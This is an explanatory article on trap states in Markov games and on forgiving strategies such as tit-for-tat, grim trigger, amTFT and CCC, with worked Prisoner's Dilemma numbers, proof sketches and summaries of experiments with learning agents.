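# Heaven-or-hell states in Markov games, where one defection can end cooperation for good

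## Markov games, defection and states that cannot be left

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of an interaction that runs over many rounds. In each round the players act at the same time, and their joint actions determine both their immediate rewards and the probabilities of each possible next state. Economists have used such games to model resource extraction and capital accumulation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, researchers use Markov games to train agents that share an environment with others.

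Many Markov games are social dilemmas, in which the players do best together if everyone cooperates, yet each can gain by defecting. Under several strategies for these games, players punish a defection briefly and then return to cooperating. This approach assumes that the players can still obtain their earlier payoffs. In some games, however, one defection moves them to a state from which they can never regain those payoffs, even if they all cooperate again.

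### Why tit-for-tat can afford to forgive

The simplest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below and all figures computed from them are illustrative. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
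| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both players defect they get 1 each, while if both cooperate they get 3 each.

Repetition changes the calculation, because today's choice can affect how the partner behaves tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward t rounds ahead counts for δ^t of its face value. Take δ = 0.9, which one can also read as a 90% chance that another round follows. Mutual cooperation for ever is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 to each player, and mutual defection for ever is worth 10. (Reinforcement learning texts usually write γ for the discount factor. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*,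 a dictionary between the two fields, calls this clash the most frequent source of confusion for people who read both.)

Tit-for-tat is the classic strategy for the repeated game. It cooperates in the first round, then copies its partner's last move. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, list its attractions: it is easy to explain, starts by cooperating, rewards a cooperative partner, avoids being exploited and forgives.

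Suppose a player defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again. The player earns 5 in the first round, 0 in the second while the partner retaliates, and 3 in every round after that. The defection gains the player 2, but the retaliation takes away 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the discounted total is 29.3 instead of 30. One round of punishment is enough to make the defection unprofitable. From the third round on, both players again face a future worth 30, because the payoff table is the same as in round one, and so the partner loses little by forgiving.

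Grim trigger is a harsher strategy that cooperates until the first defection, then defects forever. A player who defects against it gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Defecting against grim trigger brings no gain when 3 / (1 − δ) is at least 5 + δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. Tit-for-tat needs 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3, so grim trigger also deters some impatient partners whom tit-for-tat would not.

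The drawback of grim trigger is that it treats an accidental defection exactly like a deliberate one, so a single defection caused by noise ends cooperation permanently. This is much of the reason designers of strategies for richer games have looked for punishments that end. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) punishes for just long enough to outweigh the partner's gain, and consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) cooperates as long as the agent's own average reward stays high enough.

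### States, policies and values

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state, but Markov games can have many. A two-player Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function and a transition function. For every combination of state and joint action, the reward function gives each player's reward, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on how the players got there. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, describe the model as a generalisation of the Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a changing environment.

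A policy is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. Given a state s and a policy for each player, the value of s to player i is the discounted reward that i can expect from there on:

V_i(s) = E[ r_i(0) + δ r_i(1) + δ² r_i(2) + … ]

where r_i(t) is player i's reward t rounds later and E stands for the expectation over chance. Some proofs use the long-run average reward per round instead. Peysakhovich and Lerer do so, and remark that for δ close enough to 1 the best policy is the same under both measures. At δ = 0.9 the choice can still matter. Under the average a single round's gain vanishes altogether: a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then behaves still averages 3.

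With many states, cooperation is no longer a single action. *Sequential social dilemmas* is the usual term for Markov games in which players cooperate or defect through whole policies, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) puts it in a short survey of cooperation games. One example is Fishery, a game Peysakhovich and Lerer built for their experiments. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Fish spawn young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it, and a mature fish is worth 3. An agent cooperates by leaving the young fish for its partner to catch once they mature, which takes restraint over many steps.

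So the definitions have to refer to policies. The cooperative policies are the pair that maximises the sum of both players' rewards from a given state. In the example, the two players together get 6 a round when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. The sum is a natural measure of welfare in a symmetric game, but Clifton and Riché also mention measures that give weight to the worse-off player. If several pairs of policies reach the maximum, the players have a second problem besides the temptation to defect, because each may be cooperating in a way that does not fit the other's. Peysakhovich and Lerer explicitly assume that this problem does not arise.

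The punishment policies (or defecting policies) are a pair that gives both players less reward than cooperation and forms a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Mutual defection for ever qualifies, because a player who switches to cooperation against a steady defector gets 0 instead of 1. The equilibrium condition makes the threat believable, since a player who expects the other to defect has no reason to do anything else. Other designs drop this condition. For example, Clifton and Riché train their punishing agent to minimise the partner's reward, even when this lowers the punisher's own reward. In the running example, both approaches lead to defection, because it is both the selfish reply to a defector and the action that hurts the partner most.

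### One action, two closed regions

An absorbing state is a state that the players cannot leave once they have entered it. A closed set of states is a set that the players may move around inside but cannot leave. Neither needs to be bad. For example, both players might collect 3 forever in an absorbing state.

Suppose two players each choose once, in a starting state, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they enter a region where each earns 3 a round. If either defects, they enter a different region where each earns 1. They can never leave the region they enter. A game like this can be described as "heaven or hell". The theory of single learning agents includes a similar example, in which one agent's first action settles its whole future.

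Adding one state turns the running example into a game of this kind. Call the original state, with the payoffs in the table, the good state. The players stay in it as long as both cooperate. If either defects, they collect that round's rewards from the table and then move to a ruined state, which is absorbing and gives each player a reward of 1 per round regardless of what they do. The players can therefore move from heaven (the good state) to hell (the ruined state) after any round, not just the first, and they can never return.

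The ruined state is worth 10 to each player. It is a trap state, meaning that the players cannot regain the payoffs of the original cooperation however they play from there. A lone defector in the good state therefore gets 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and leaves the partner with 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while two players who defect together get 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 each. Each player does best by matching the partner's move, since cooperating yields 30 rather than 14 if the partner cooperates, and defecting yields 10 rather than 9 if the partner defects.

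That ordering turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a stag hunt as a game in which cooperation has the highest payoff, but only for agents who expect others to cooperate too. Peysakhovich and Lerer reserve the term "social dilemma" for games in which a player facing a steady cooperator does better by not cooperating. By that definition, the game is no longer a social dilemma, because the ruined state leaves a defector worse off even if the partner never retaliates.

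The deterrent depends on the defector suffering along with everyone else. Suppose the ruined state gives the defector 3 a round and the other player nothing. A lone defection is then worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, more than the 30 from continued cooperation. Defection is tempting again, and because cooperation has already ended, the injured player cannot punish the defector by withdrawing it.

Even in the symmetric version, players can enter the bad state by accident. Suppose each player slips in 1% of rounds, independently of the other. The chance of no slip is 0.99² ≈ 0.98 in one round and about 13% over a hundred rounds. The good state is then worth about 26.9 to each player. In the ordinary repeated game, with the same slips and players who otherwise keep cooperating, the value would be about 29.9. It is higher because a slip there loses only a fraction of one round's reward on average, while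 a slip in the Markov game loses the rewards of cooperation in all later rounds.

In Fishery, new fish keep spawning at random, so a period of greedy fishing does not empty the lake for good. Peysakhovich and Lerer restrict their theorem to games in which the long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state. The game with the ruined state violates that assumption, because two players who always cooperate average 3 if they start in the good state and 1 if they start in the ruined one.

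### A ruined world and a partner who never forgives

Anna plays the ordinary repeated game against a partner who uses grim trigger. She defects once, then keeps defecting in every later round because cooperating would earn her only 0. Ben defects once in the game with the ruined state. Both players earn 5 and then 1 in every later round, worth 14 in total. Their partners earn 0 and then 1 in every later round, so someone who saw only the rewards could not tell the two cases apart.

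Anna and her partner are still in the good state. If both went back to cooperating tomorrow, each would have a future worth 30. The only obstacle is a rule her partner follows, based on remembered play. Ben and his partner would still get 10 whatever they agreed to do, because the obstacle is in the game itself. Only Ben is in a trap state as defined above, because the definition depends on what any joint play could reach.

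This distinction is easy to lose when writing a game down. A strategy such as tit-for-tat has to remember the previous round, and modelers often put that memory into the state. In their experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Clifton and Riché give the learning agent the last pair of actions as its state. If grim trigger is modeled the same way, the game gains a state that means "the partner has seen a defection". No later action can change that state, so it is formally absorbing, just like the ruined state.

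For Anna alone, that description is correct. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed, but fails once they are learning too. A partner running an unchangeable grim program is part of Anna's environment, and knowing that cooperation is possible in principle won't help her much when she decides how to act against it. But to find out whether the game itself permits forgiveness, we have to take the partner's grudge back out of the list of states and ask what both players could reach if both changed course.

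Traps in memory may also be invisible from outside. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a paper on agents built from language models, includes "grim reciprocators" among the test partners in its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One type cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Another does the same after two defections. According to the paper, a player cannot know in advance how such a partner will react, and the best course is to cooperate.

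In the running example, a player could defect once to find out which type the opponent is. Against the tolerant type, defecting once and then cooperating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, which is 2 more than always cooperating. Against the strict type, the same defection is worth 14, which is 16 less than always cooperating. The player would have to be at least 8/9 (about 89%) sure of facing the tolerant type for the experiment to be worthwhile.

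Some partners' memories do change. Another test partner in *Hypothetical Minds* starts out defecting, but the agent can persuade it to cooperate, after which it plays tit-for-tat. The agent then has to be more generous than tit-for-tat, because two strict tit-for-tat players who fall out of step keep taking turns to defect. With the example's payoffs, if one of two such players defects by mistake, that player earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3, while the other's payoffs are worth about 23.7. Either player can end the cycle by cooperating once after the other defects, and from the next round both earn 3 again. In the ruined state, both players still earn 1 after the same generous move.

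## Stating what a forgiving strategy guarantees

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent playing tit-for-tat can recognise a defection at once, because it sees which of two actions its partner chose. This is harder in a Markov game. A partner in Fishery who walks towards a young fish may be about to take it or may just be passing, and the loss may show up many steps later. An agent using a forgiving strategy in such a game has to measure a defection before it can decide how long to punish it.

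amTFT does this by valuing the partner's actions, and CCC by watching the agent's own rewards. The same two researchers, then both at Facebook AI Research, designed the two strategies in 2017 and proved a forgiveness guarantee for each. In both theorems one player commits to the strategy, and the question is what the other player can then gain by defecting.

### How amTFT sets the length of a punishment

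Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, start from two pairs of policies, the cooperative policies and the punishment policies. The amTFT agent begins in a cooperative phase. After each round it compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, and computes the deviation gain:

d(s, a) = Q_2(s, a) − V_2^C(s)

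Here V_2^C(s) is the partner's value at state s if both players cooperate forever. Q_2(s, a) is the partner's value if it takes action a now while the agent cooperates, and both cooperate from the next round on. In the ordinary repeated game with the payoffs used so far, Q_2 is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 for a lone defection and 30 for cooperation, so d is 2.

The agent adds these gains to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to its punishment policy for k rounds, where k is large enough to cancel the debit, and then goes back to cooperating. With exact values the threshold could be zero. In practice the agent estimates the gains, so a positive threshold keeps it from punishing small estimation errors. But a positive threshold also lets some defections go unpunished. If the threshold were 3 in the running example, a partner could defect once and gain 2 without being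 punished. A second defection would bring the debit to 4 and trigger a punishment.

To choose k, the agent looks at the state s′ that follows the deviation. Let V_2^{D,k}(s′) be the partner's value if both players follow the punishment policies for k rounds and then cooperate for ever. The agent needs the smallest k for which

δ × [V_2^C(s′) − V_2^{D,k}(s′)] > d

The bracketed term is the partner's loss from the punishment, and δ appears because the punishment starts one round after the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich print the inequality with its sign reversed, which would require the punished value to exceed the cooperative one and contradicts their own proof. They also include a multiplier, so that a designer can require a punishment that more than cancels the gain.

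In the running example each round of mutual defection costs the partner 2, because it earns 1 instead of 3.

| Rounds of punishment | Discounted loss to the defector | Total from defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 30.20 |
| 2 | 3.42 | 28.58 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 27.12 |
| For ever | 18.00 | 14.00 |

Continued cooperation is worth 30. One round of punishment leaves the defector slightly ahead and two rounds leave it behind, so k is 2.

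Tit-for-tat deterred the same defection with a single round of retaliation because the defector has to cooperate during that round to end the retaliation, and so earns 0. An amTFT agent stops punishing after k rounds whatever the partner does, so the partner may as well defect during those rounds and earn 1.

The punishment also lowers the agent's own total, which is 23.58 with k = 2 and would have been 27 if the agent had ignored the defection. Both totals include the 0 it earned in the round of the defection.

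### The theorem and its proof

Lerer and Peysakhovich's Theorem 1 rests on two conditions. Write d* for the largest deviation gain available to the partner anywhere in the game.

1. At every state, the partner's payoff gap (its value under mutual cooperation minus its value under mutual punishment) is greater than d*/δ.
2. During a punishment phase of any length, the partner's best reply is to follow its own punishment policy until the phase ends and then cooperate.

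If both hold, the partner maximises its reward by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent is in its cooperative phase and following the punishment policy whenever the agent is punishing. Such a partner defects only by mistake, and after a mistake both players return to their cooperative policies within a limited number of rounds.

The proof first has to establish that a long enough punishment exists. Let G(s) be the payoff gap at state s, and let s_k be the state the players reach after k rounds of punishment from s′. The partner's loss is then

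V_2^C(s′) − V_2^{D,k}(s′) = G(s′) − δ^k × E[G(s_k)]

The first term is what the partner would lose if the punishment lasted for ever, and the second is what it gets back when cooperation resumes. Rewards are bounded, so G is bounded too, and the second term shrinks towards zero as k grows. The loss therefore approaches G(s′), which is greater than d*/δ by the first condition. So the loss exceeds d*/δ for some finite k, and multiplying by δ gives the inequality the agent needs. In the running example, G is 20 at the only state, well above 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22.

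The second condition settles what the partner does once a punishment has begun, namely follow its own punishment policy and wait.

The remaining case is the cooperative phase. If the partner departs from cooperation in one round and then follows the plan the theorem prescribes, it gains at most d and loses more than d in the punishment that follows, so it ends up worse off. The one-shot deviation principle rules out gains from longer and more elaborate schemes. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which looks for ways to stop learning agents from colluding, gives the principle in its standard form: strategies are in equilibrium after every possible history exactly when no player can gain by deviating for a single period and then reverting. The principle applies here because the amTFT agent's strategy is fixed, so the partner faces a single-agent decision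 problem whose state includes the number of punishment rounds left.

The first condition has to hold at *every* state because the punishment starts in whichever state the defection leads to. A wide gap at the state where the partner defects does not help if the gap at the next state is narrow, and in the ruined state of the running example the gap is zero. The theorem guarantees that both players return to their cooperative policies, but not that those policies will earn as much as before.

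The second condition requires more than a Nash equilibrium. The punishment policies are best replies to each other if both players follow them forever, but here the partner knows that cooperation will resume after k rounds and may want to prepare for it. Suppose two farmers punish each other by neglecting a shared canal. A farmer who expects cooperation to resume next week might start repairs during the punishment, and would then lose less than the amount used to calculate k. This cannot happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because nothing a player does in one round changes the next round's payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich discuss relaxing this condition. One could, for instance, compute the partner's best reply to a punishment of each length and choose k based on the partner's loss under that reply.

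### How patient the partner has to be

In the running example, the payoff gap is 2 / (1 − δ) and d*/δ is 2/δ, so the first condition holds when δ is above 1/2. Apart from the borderline case of δ = 1/2, grim trigger deters defection under the same condition, because the gap measures what a partner loses if punishment never ends. In effect, amTFT takes a permanent punishment that would deter defection and shortens it as far as it can while still deterring defection.

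A punishment of fixed length requires more patience. Two rounds of mutual defection deter the partner only if δ + δ² > 1, which means δ above about 0.62. At δ = 0.55 the theorem's condition still holds, but the agent has to punish for three rounds.

This matters when someone tests one strategy with a threshold derived for another. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents play repeated games, with a set chance after each round that the game continues. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, its code uses a "contrite" strategy with finite punishment (contrite strategies generally let a player who defected accept the punishment without retaliating), but the formula for the minimum continuation probability comes from the simpler grim trigger. That formula gives the minimum probability at which the harshest punishment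 works. A particular shorter punishment may not work at that probability, so anyone who fixes the punishment length k in advance should redo the calculation for that k.

### CCC and its long-run guarantees

amTFT requires the agent to see what the partner did and to predict its consequences. In Fishery the agents cannot see across the lake. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed CCC for games like this, in which an agent may observe little more than its own rewards.

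The agent keeps track of its average reward per round so far. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold T and follows its punishment policy otherwise, where

T = (1 − α) × ρ_CC + α × ρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. In the running example ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so with α = 0.1 the threshold is 2.7.

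Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees about the long run:

- If the partner follows its cooperative policy, both players' average rewards converge to those of mutual cooperation.
- If the partner behaves so that the agent's long-run average stays below T, the partner's own average ends up no higher than under mutual punishment.

The first guarantee assumes that an agent earns at least ρ_CC when it mixes its punishment and cooperative policies against a steady cooperator. This is a natural assumption in a social dilemma, where an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. The agent's average must then rise above T, and its total reward exceeds the threshold by a growing margin. Eventually the margin is large enough to absorb any run of bad luck, and the agent almost certainly never punishes again. The second guarantee covers the case where the agent's average settles below T. From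 some point on, the agent then punishes in every round, and because the punishment policies are in equilibrium, the partner cannot do better than ρ_DD, its average under mutual punishment.

The assumption about mixing can fail when cooperation takes several rounds. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching gets stuck in the middle and earns nothing. They fix this with two thresholds, a lower one for starting to punish and a higher one for stopping, so that the agent sticks with each policy for long stretches.

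Both guarantees also depend on reward ergodicity, the assumption that for any pair of policies, each player's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Without it, there would be no single ρ_CC on which to base a threshold. The first proof also uses the assumption when the agent returns to cooperation. The players may by then be in a very different state from where they started, and mutual cooperation must still earn ρ_CC from there.

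Peysakhovich and Lerer give a sufficient condition for reward-ergodicity that is easier to check. Once both policies are fixed, the game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The chain is "unichain" if it has only one set of states that it keeps revisiting forever, even if it passes through temporary states first. If every pair of policies produces a unichain process, the game is reward-ergodic. A game can be reward-ergodic without meeting this condition, since it could have two separate closed regions that yield the same rewards. They also suggest extending CCC to some games without ergodicity. For example, if a hidden and permanent factor multiplies both players' rewards, the agent can judge its partner by the inequality between their rewards instead of by its own average reward.

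### Repaying a CCC agent, and taking advantage of one

A CCC agent forgives when its average reward recovers, so its punishments have no fixed length. The partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

Suppose the partner in the running example defects in the first round and then cooperates. The agent earns 0 in that round, then punishes for two rounds and earns 5 in each. Its average is now 3.33, so it cooperates from the fourth round on. The partner's discounted total is about 26.9, below 30.

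But if the partner defects for the first hundred rounds, the agent earns 0 once and then 1 in each of the next 99 rounds. To lift the agent's average back above 2.7, the partner would have to cooperate for 75 rounds while the agent defects. A partner who cares only about its long-run average would accept this, because it would end up with 3 a round instead of 1. A partner with δ = 0.9 would keep defecting, because that is worth 10 to it today, while cooperation after 75 rounds of earning nothing is worth about 0.01.

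A long record of cooperation has the opposite effect. After a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner can defect twelve times in a row before the agent's average drops below 2.7 and the agent responds.

The second guarantee also covers only partners who push the agent below the threshold. A partner who defects in slightly under a tenth of all rounds keeps the agent just above 2.7 and averages nearly 3.2, more than it would get by always cooperating. Lowering α reduces what such a partner can gain but makes the agent more likely to punish an innocent one. CCC thus makes cooperation better for the partner than persistent defection in the long run, but it does not make cooperation the partner's best reply.

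The two strategies also differ in whether they respond to the outcome or to the partner's choice. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with a psychology experiment in which one player divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually does not. If the fair die produces an unfair split, a CCC agent counts the partner as a defector, while an amTFT agent looks at which die the partner chose.

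### Coins, Pong and Fishery

The original experiments, from 2017, use small games. In each game, the researchers trained cooperative policies by rewarding agents for both players' scores, and selfish policies by rewarding each agent only for its own score. They then used the selfish policies as punishment.

In Coins, two agents move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. In self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT agents scored 63 and grim-trigger agents scored 2. In theory, grim trigger deters defection at least as well, but agents with learned policies sometimes misjudge a move, and grim trigger does not return to cooperation after such a mistake.

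The Pong Player's Dilemma is a version of the Atari game in which the scorer gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so two cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth. Peysakhovich and Lerer used it to compare both strategies on three measures, using 18 pairs of agents trained for the amTFT work. *Self-match* is what a strategy earns against itself. *Safety* is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. The *incentive to cooperate* is what a partner earns against the strategy by cooperating, minus what the partner earns by defecting.

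| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

A partner did better by cooperating only against the two conditional strategies, and both lost far less to a defector than the unconditional cooperator did. In theory, two amTFT agents with exact values would never punish each other and would score 0, but here they scored slightly lower, at −1.6. CCC did as well as amTFT with much less computation, though it lost this advantage in a variant with riskier penalties.

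In Fishery, each agent has its own 5 × 5 half of the lake. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs under each reward scheme, matched CCC agents against pure cooperators and pure defectors, and then ran a tournament of 1,000-step games. A threshold based on the long-run average would be unreliable early in a game, so the agents compared their total reward so far with the totals from simulated games after the same number of steps. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon kept defectors from fully exploiting them.

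The Pong and Fishery tournaments show that the strategies can work with imperfect learned policies. But the partners were fixed cooperators, fixed defectors and other conditional agents, and none of them searched for the most profitable way to cheat. The scores therefore do not measure how close the strategies come to making cooperation a best reply.

### Tests in learned trading and changing environments

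In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) searched for a profitable way to cheat. They trained pairs of agents to sell 100 units each of the same asset over ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both agents, so they do best jointly if neither sells too fast. The agents had no programmed punishment, yet in all ten training runs both had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium.

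To find a deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule, which could not react. The new agent found a more profitable schedule in every run. The researchers then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that schedule before returning to its own learned policy. This one-shot deviation is much like the one in the amTFT proof. The other agent sold faster from the second to the fifth period, while the deviator still had stock to sell. In all ten runs and in both roles, the deviator lost more from this faster selling than it had gained by deviating.

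The punisher also lost almost nothing on average by punishing, whereas an amTFT agent in the running example loses as much from the punishment as the defector does. The result supports the deterrence half of a forgiveness guarantee, but only for the single deviation tested, while Theorem 1 covers every deviation. It is weaker evidence about forgiveness, because each game lasts ten periods, the agents remember nothing from earlier games, and the punisher slows its sales later on partly because it has less left to sell.

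Pricing games provide better evidence of forgiveness. Koulouris and Campajola describe earlier work by Calvano and colleagues in which learning agents retaliated temporarily against a forced price cut, then gradually raised their prices again. They report a similar pattern of punishment and recovery in some simulated electricity markets. The "cooperation" in these cases is collusion at other people's expense, but the incentives have the same structure.

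Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study tit-for-tat in games where the players' actions move the environment between a resource-rich state and a resource-poor one, under three different transition rules. A Bayesian player revises its behaviour as it gathers evidence about its opponent. They found that Bayesian tit-for-tat resists invasion by many reactive strategies, which respond to the opponent's moves without this kind of learning, and that it does more to keep the environment in the rich state. Unlike the amTFT theorem, this result about which strategies survive in an evolving population does not bound what a single partner could gain by defecting.

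### Conditions to check

The table applies the conditions to the ordinary repeated game, with δ = 0.9.

| Condition | Strategy | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff gap exceeds d*/δ at every state | amTFT | Yes: 20 against 2.22 |
| The punishment policy is the partner's best reply during a punishment of any length | amTFT | Yes: defecting earns 1 instead of 0 and changes nothing later |
| The agent sees the partner's actions and can value their consequences | amTFT | Yes: the payoff table is known |
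| Long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state, for any pair of policies | CCC | Yes: there is only one state |
| Mixing in punishment against a cooperator does not lower the agent's own average | CCC | Yes: defecting earns 5 instead of 3 |
| The partner cares about its long-run average | CCC | No: at δ = 0.9 the next few rounds dominate |
| The punishment policies are in equilibrium and pay both players less than cooperation | Both | Yes: 1 a round instead of 3 |
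| Any two cooperative policies fit together | Both | Yes: there is only one way to cooperate |

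## Checking whether one defection can end cooperation for good

Two of the conditions behind the forgiveness guarantees, amTFT's payoff gap and CCC's reward ergodicity, depend on which states the players can reach. In a game with several states, anyone who knows the full rules (every reward and every transition probability) can look for traps in five steps:

1. Draw the transition graph, with a point for each state and an arrow from one state to another wherever some joint action can lead there.
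2. Find the closed sets of states, which have no arrows leading out.
3. For each state that one defection can lead to, compute the best joint value, which is the largest discounted total the two players can still earn together.
4. Compute the partner's payoff gap at that state.
5. Compare the gap with the deviation gain from the defection.

Steps 1 to 3 show whether a defection does lasting damage, and steps 4 and 5 show whether the threat of punishment can deter it. A game can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

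The procedure only works for someone who knows the rules in advance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows why with the single-agent version of heaven or hell. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead cannot safely find out by trying them, because it cannot undo a wrong choice.

### Drawing the graph and finding closed sets

It helps to label each arrow with the joint actions that produce it. In the running example with the ruined state, the good state has an arrow back to itself for mutual cooperation and an arrow to the ruined state for the other three joint actions. The ruined state's only arrow goes back to itself. The graph should leave out the partner's memory of past defections.

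In a larger game, the first step is to group the states, putting two together if the players can get from each to the other. These groups are the strongly connected components of the graph, and standard algorithms find them in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. A component with no arrow to any other component is a closed set, or bottom component. If the good state is in a bottom component, the players can always get back to it, though perhaps slowly. Otherwise, some sequence of joint actions leads to a state from which they cannot return to it, and the labels on the arrows show whether a single defection is enough.

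*TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring a reward function from demonstrations, defines a trap state for a single agent in almost the same way, as a state from which every action leads to another trap state. It adds that such states usually carry no negative reward, so looking for bad immediate rewards is a poor way to find them. But taken literally, the definition also fits the set of all states in any game, since no action leads out of that set. A closed set is a trap only if the players can no longer earn what they earned before, and the graph alone doesn't show whether they can.

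The name of a state is no guide either. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a paper on stabilising agents that evolve against each other, uses a resource game with three states called rich, poor and collapsed:

- In the rich state, a double defection makes the resource poor. Any other joint action leaves it rich.
- In the poor state, mutual cooperation makes it rich again with probability 0.8, and a double defection makes it collapse. If only one player defects, it stays poor.
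- In the collapsed state, mutual cooperation brings it back to poor with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays collapsed.

All three states form a single component, so the game has no trap. If the 0.2 were 0, the collapsed state would be closed. The labels also show that a lone defection in the rich state leaves the resource unchanged, so one player cannot start the decline alone.

### Computing what the players can still earn

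For step 3, imagine that one decision-maker controls both players and collects both rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the same device to explain why cooperative policies are easier to train than selfish ones, and call the decision-maker a "super-agent". Its best value W satisfies

W(s) = max over joint actions of [ r_1 + r_2 + δ × E W(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. One way to solve the equation is to start with W = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. In the good state W is 60, because the players earn 6 a round between them.

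W(s′) should be compared with the best joint value at the state the players would have reached by cooperating in that round. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 0.5^t in round t, so the payoff halves every round whatever the players do. The players can never regain their first-round payoffs, even if nobody defects. Comparing the two possible next states avoids mistaking this decline for the effect of a defection.

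A joint total can also hide one player's loss. Suppose a lone defection in the running example gave the defector 6 a round forever and the victim nothing. The best joint value afterwards would still be 60, so the check should also cover each player's value separately.

Steps 4 and 5 reduce to a single comparison. If the partner's defection pays it r_2 now and leads to s′, its deviation gain is r_2 + δ × V_2^C(s′) − V_2^C(s). Putting this into amTFT's inequality for the longest possible punishment leaves

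r_2 + δ × V_2^D(s′) < V_2^C(s)

In words, defecting once and then being punished forever must be worth less to the partner than continued cooperation. If the next state is random, its values are expectations. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a similar result for grim trigger. According to their second theorem, players can sustain cooperation if every profitable deviation leads to a state where some equilibrium leaves the deviator worse off than cooperating would have. The equilibrium has to start from the state after the deviation, because the deviation may make a previously available punishment impossible.

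The condition in the main amTFT theorem is stricter than this because it compares the gap at every state with the largest gain anywhere in the game. It is quick to check, but a game can fail it even if the only narrow gap is at a state that no tempting defection leads to.

### Three traps built from the running example

The next three games all begin in the good state, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and keeps them in that state. They differ in the payoff from defecting and in the state that follows. As before, δ is 0.9 and the numbers are illustrative.

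| | Mutual ruin | Safe refuge | Permanent downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector's reward that round | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Victim's reward that round | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Rewards in later rounds | 0 each, whatever they do | 4 to the defector and 0 to the victim, whatever they do | 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if one defects |
| If both defect at once | 1 each, then ruin | 1 each, and they stay in the good state | 1 each, then the poorer state |

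In all three graphs, a lone defection leads into a closed set that does not contain the good state. The best joint value falls from 60 to 0 in the first game and to 40 in the other two. All three are therefore traps, but they differ greatly in how the incentive to defect changes.

### Mutual ruin

A lone defector earns 5 and then nothing, whereas cooperating earns 30, so the deviation gain is 5 − 30 = −25. A selfish player who expects the partner to cooperate will not defect, even without a threat of punishment.

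A fairly distrustful player will cooperate too. Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate forever with probability p and will otherwise defect right away. Cooperating is worth 30p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 1/26, or about 4%.

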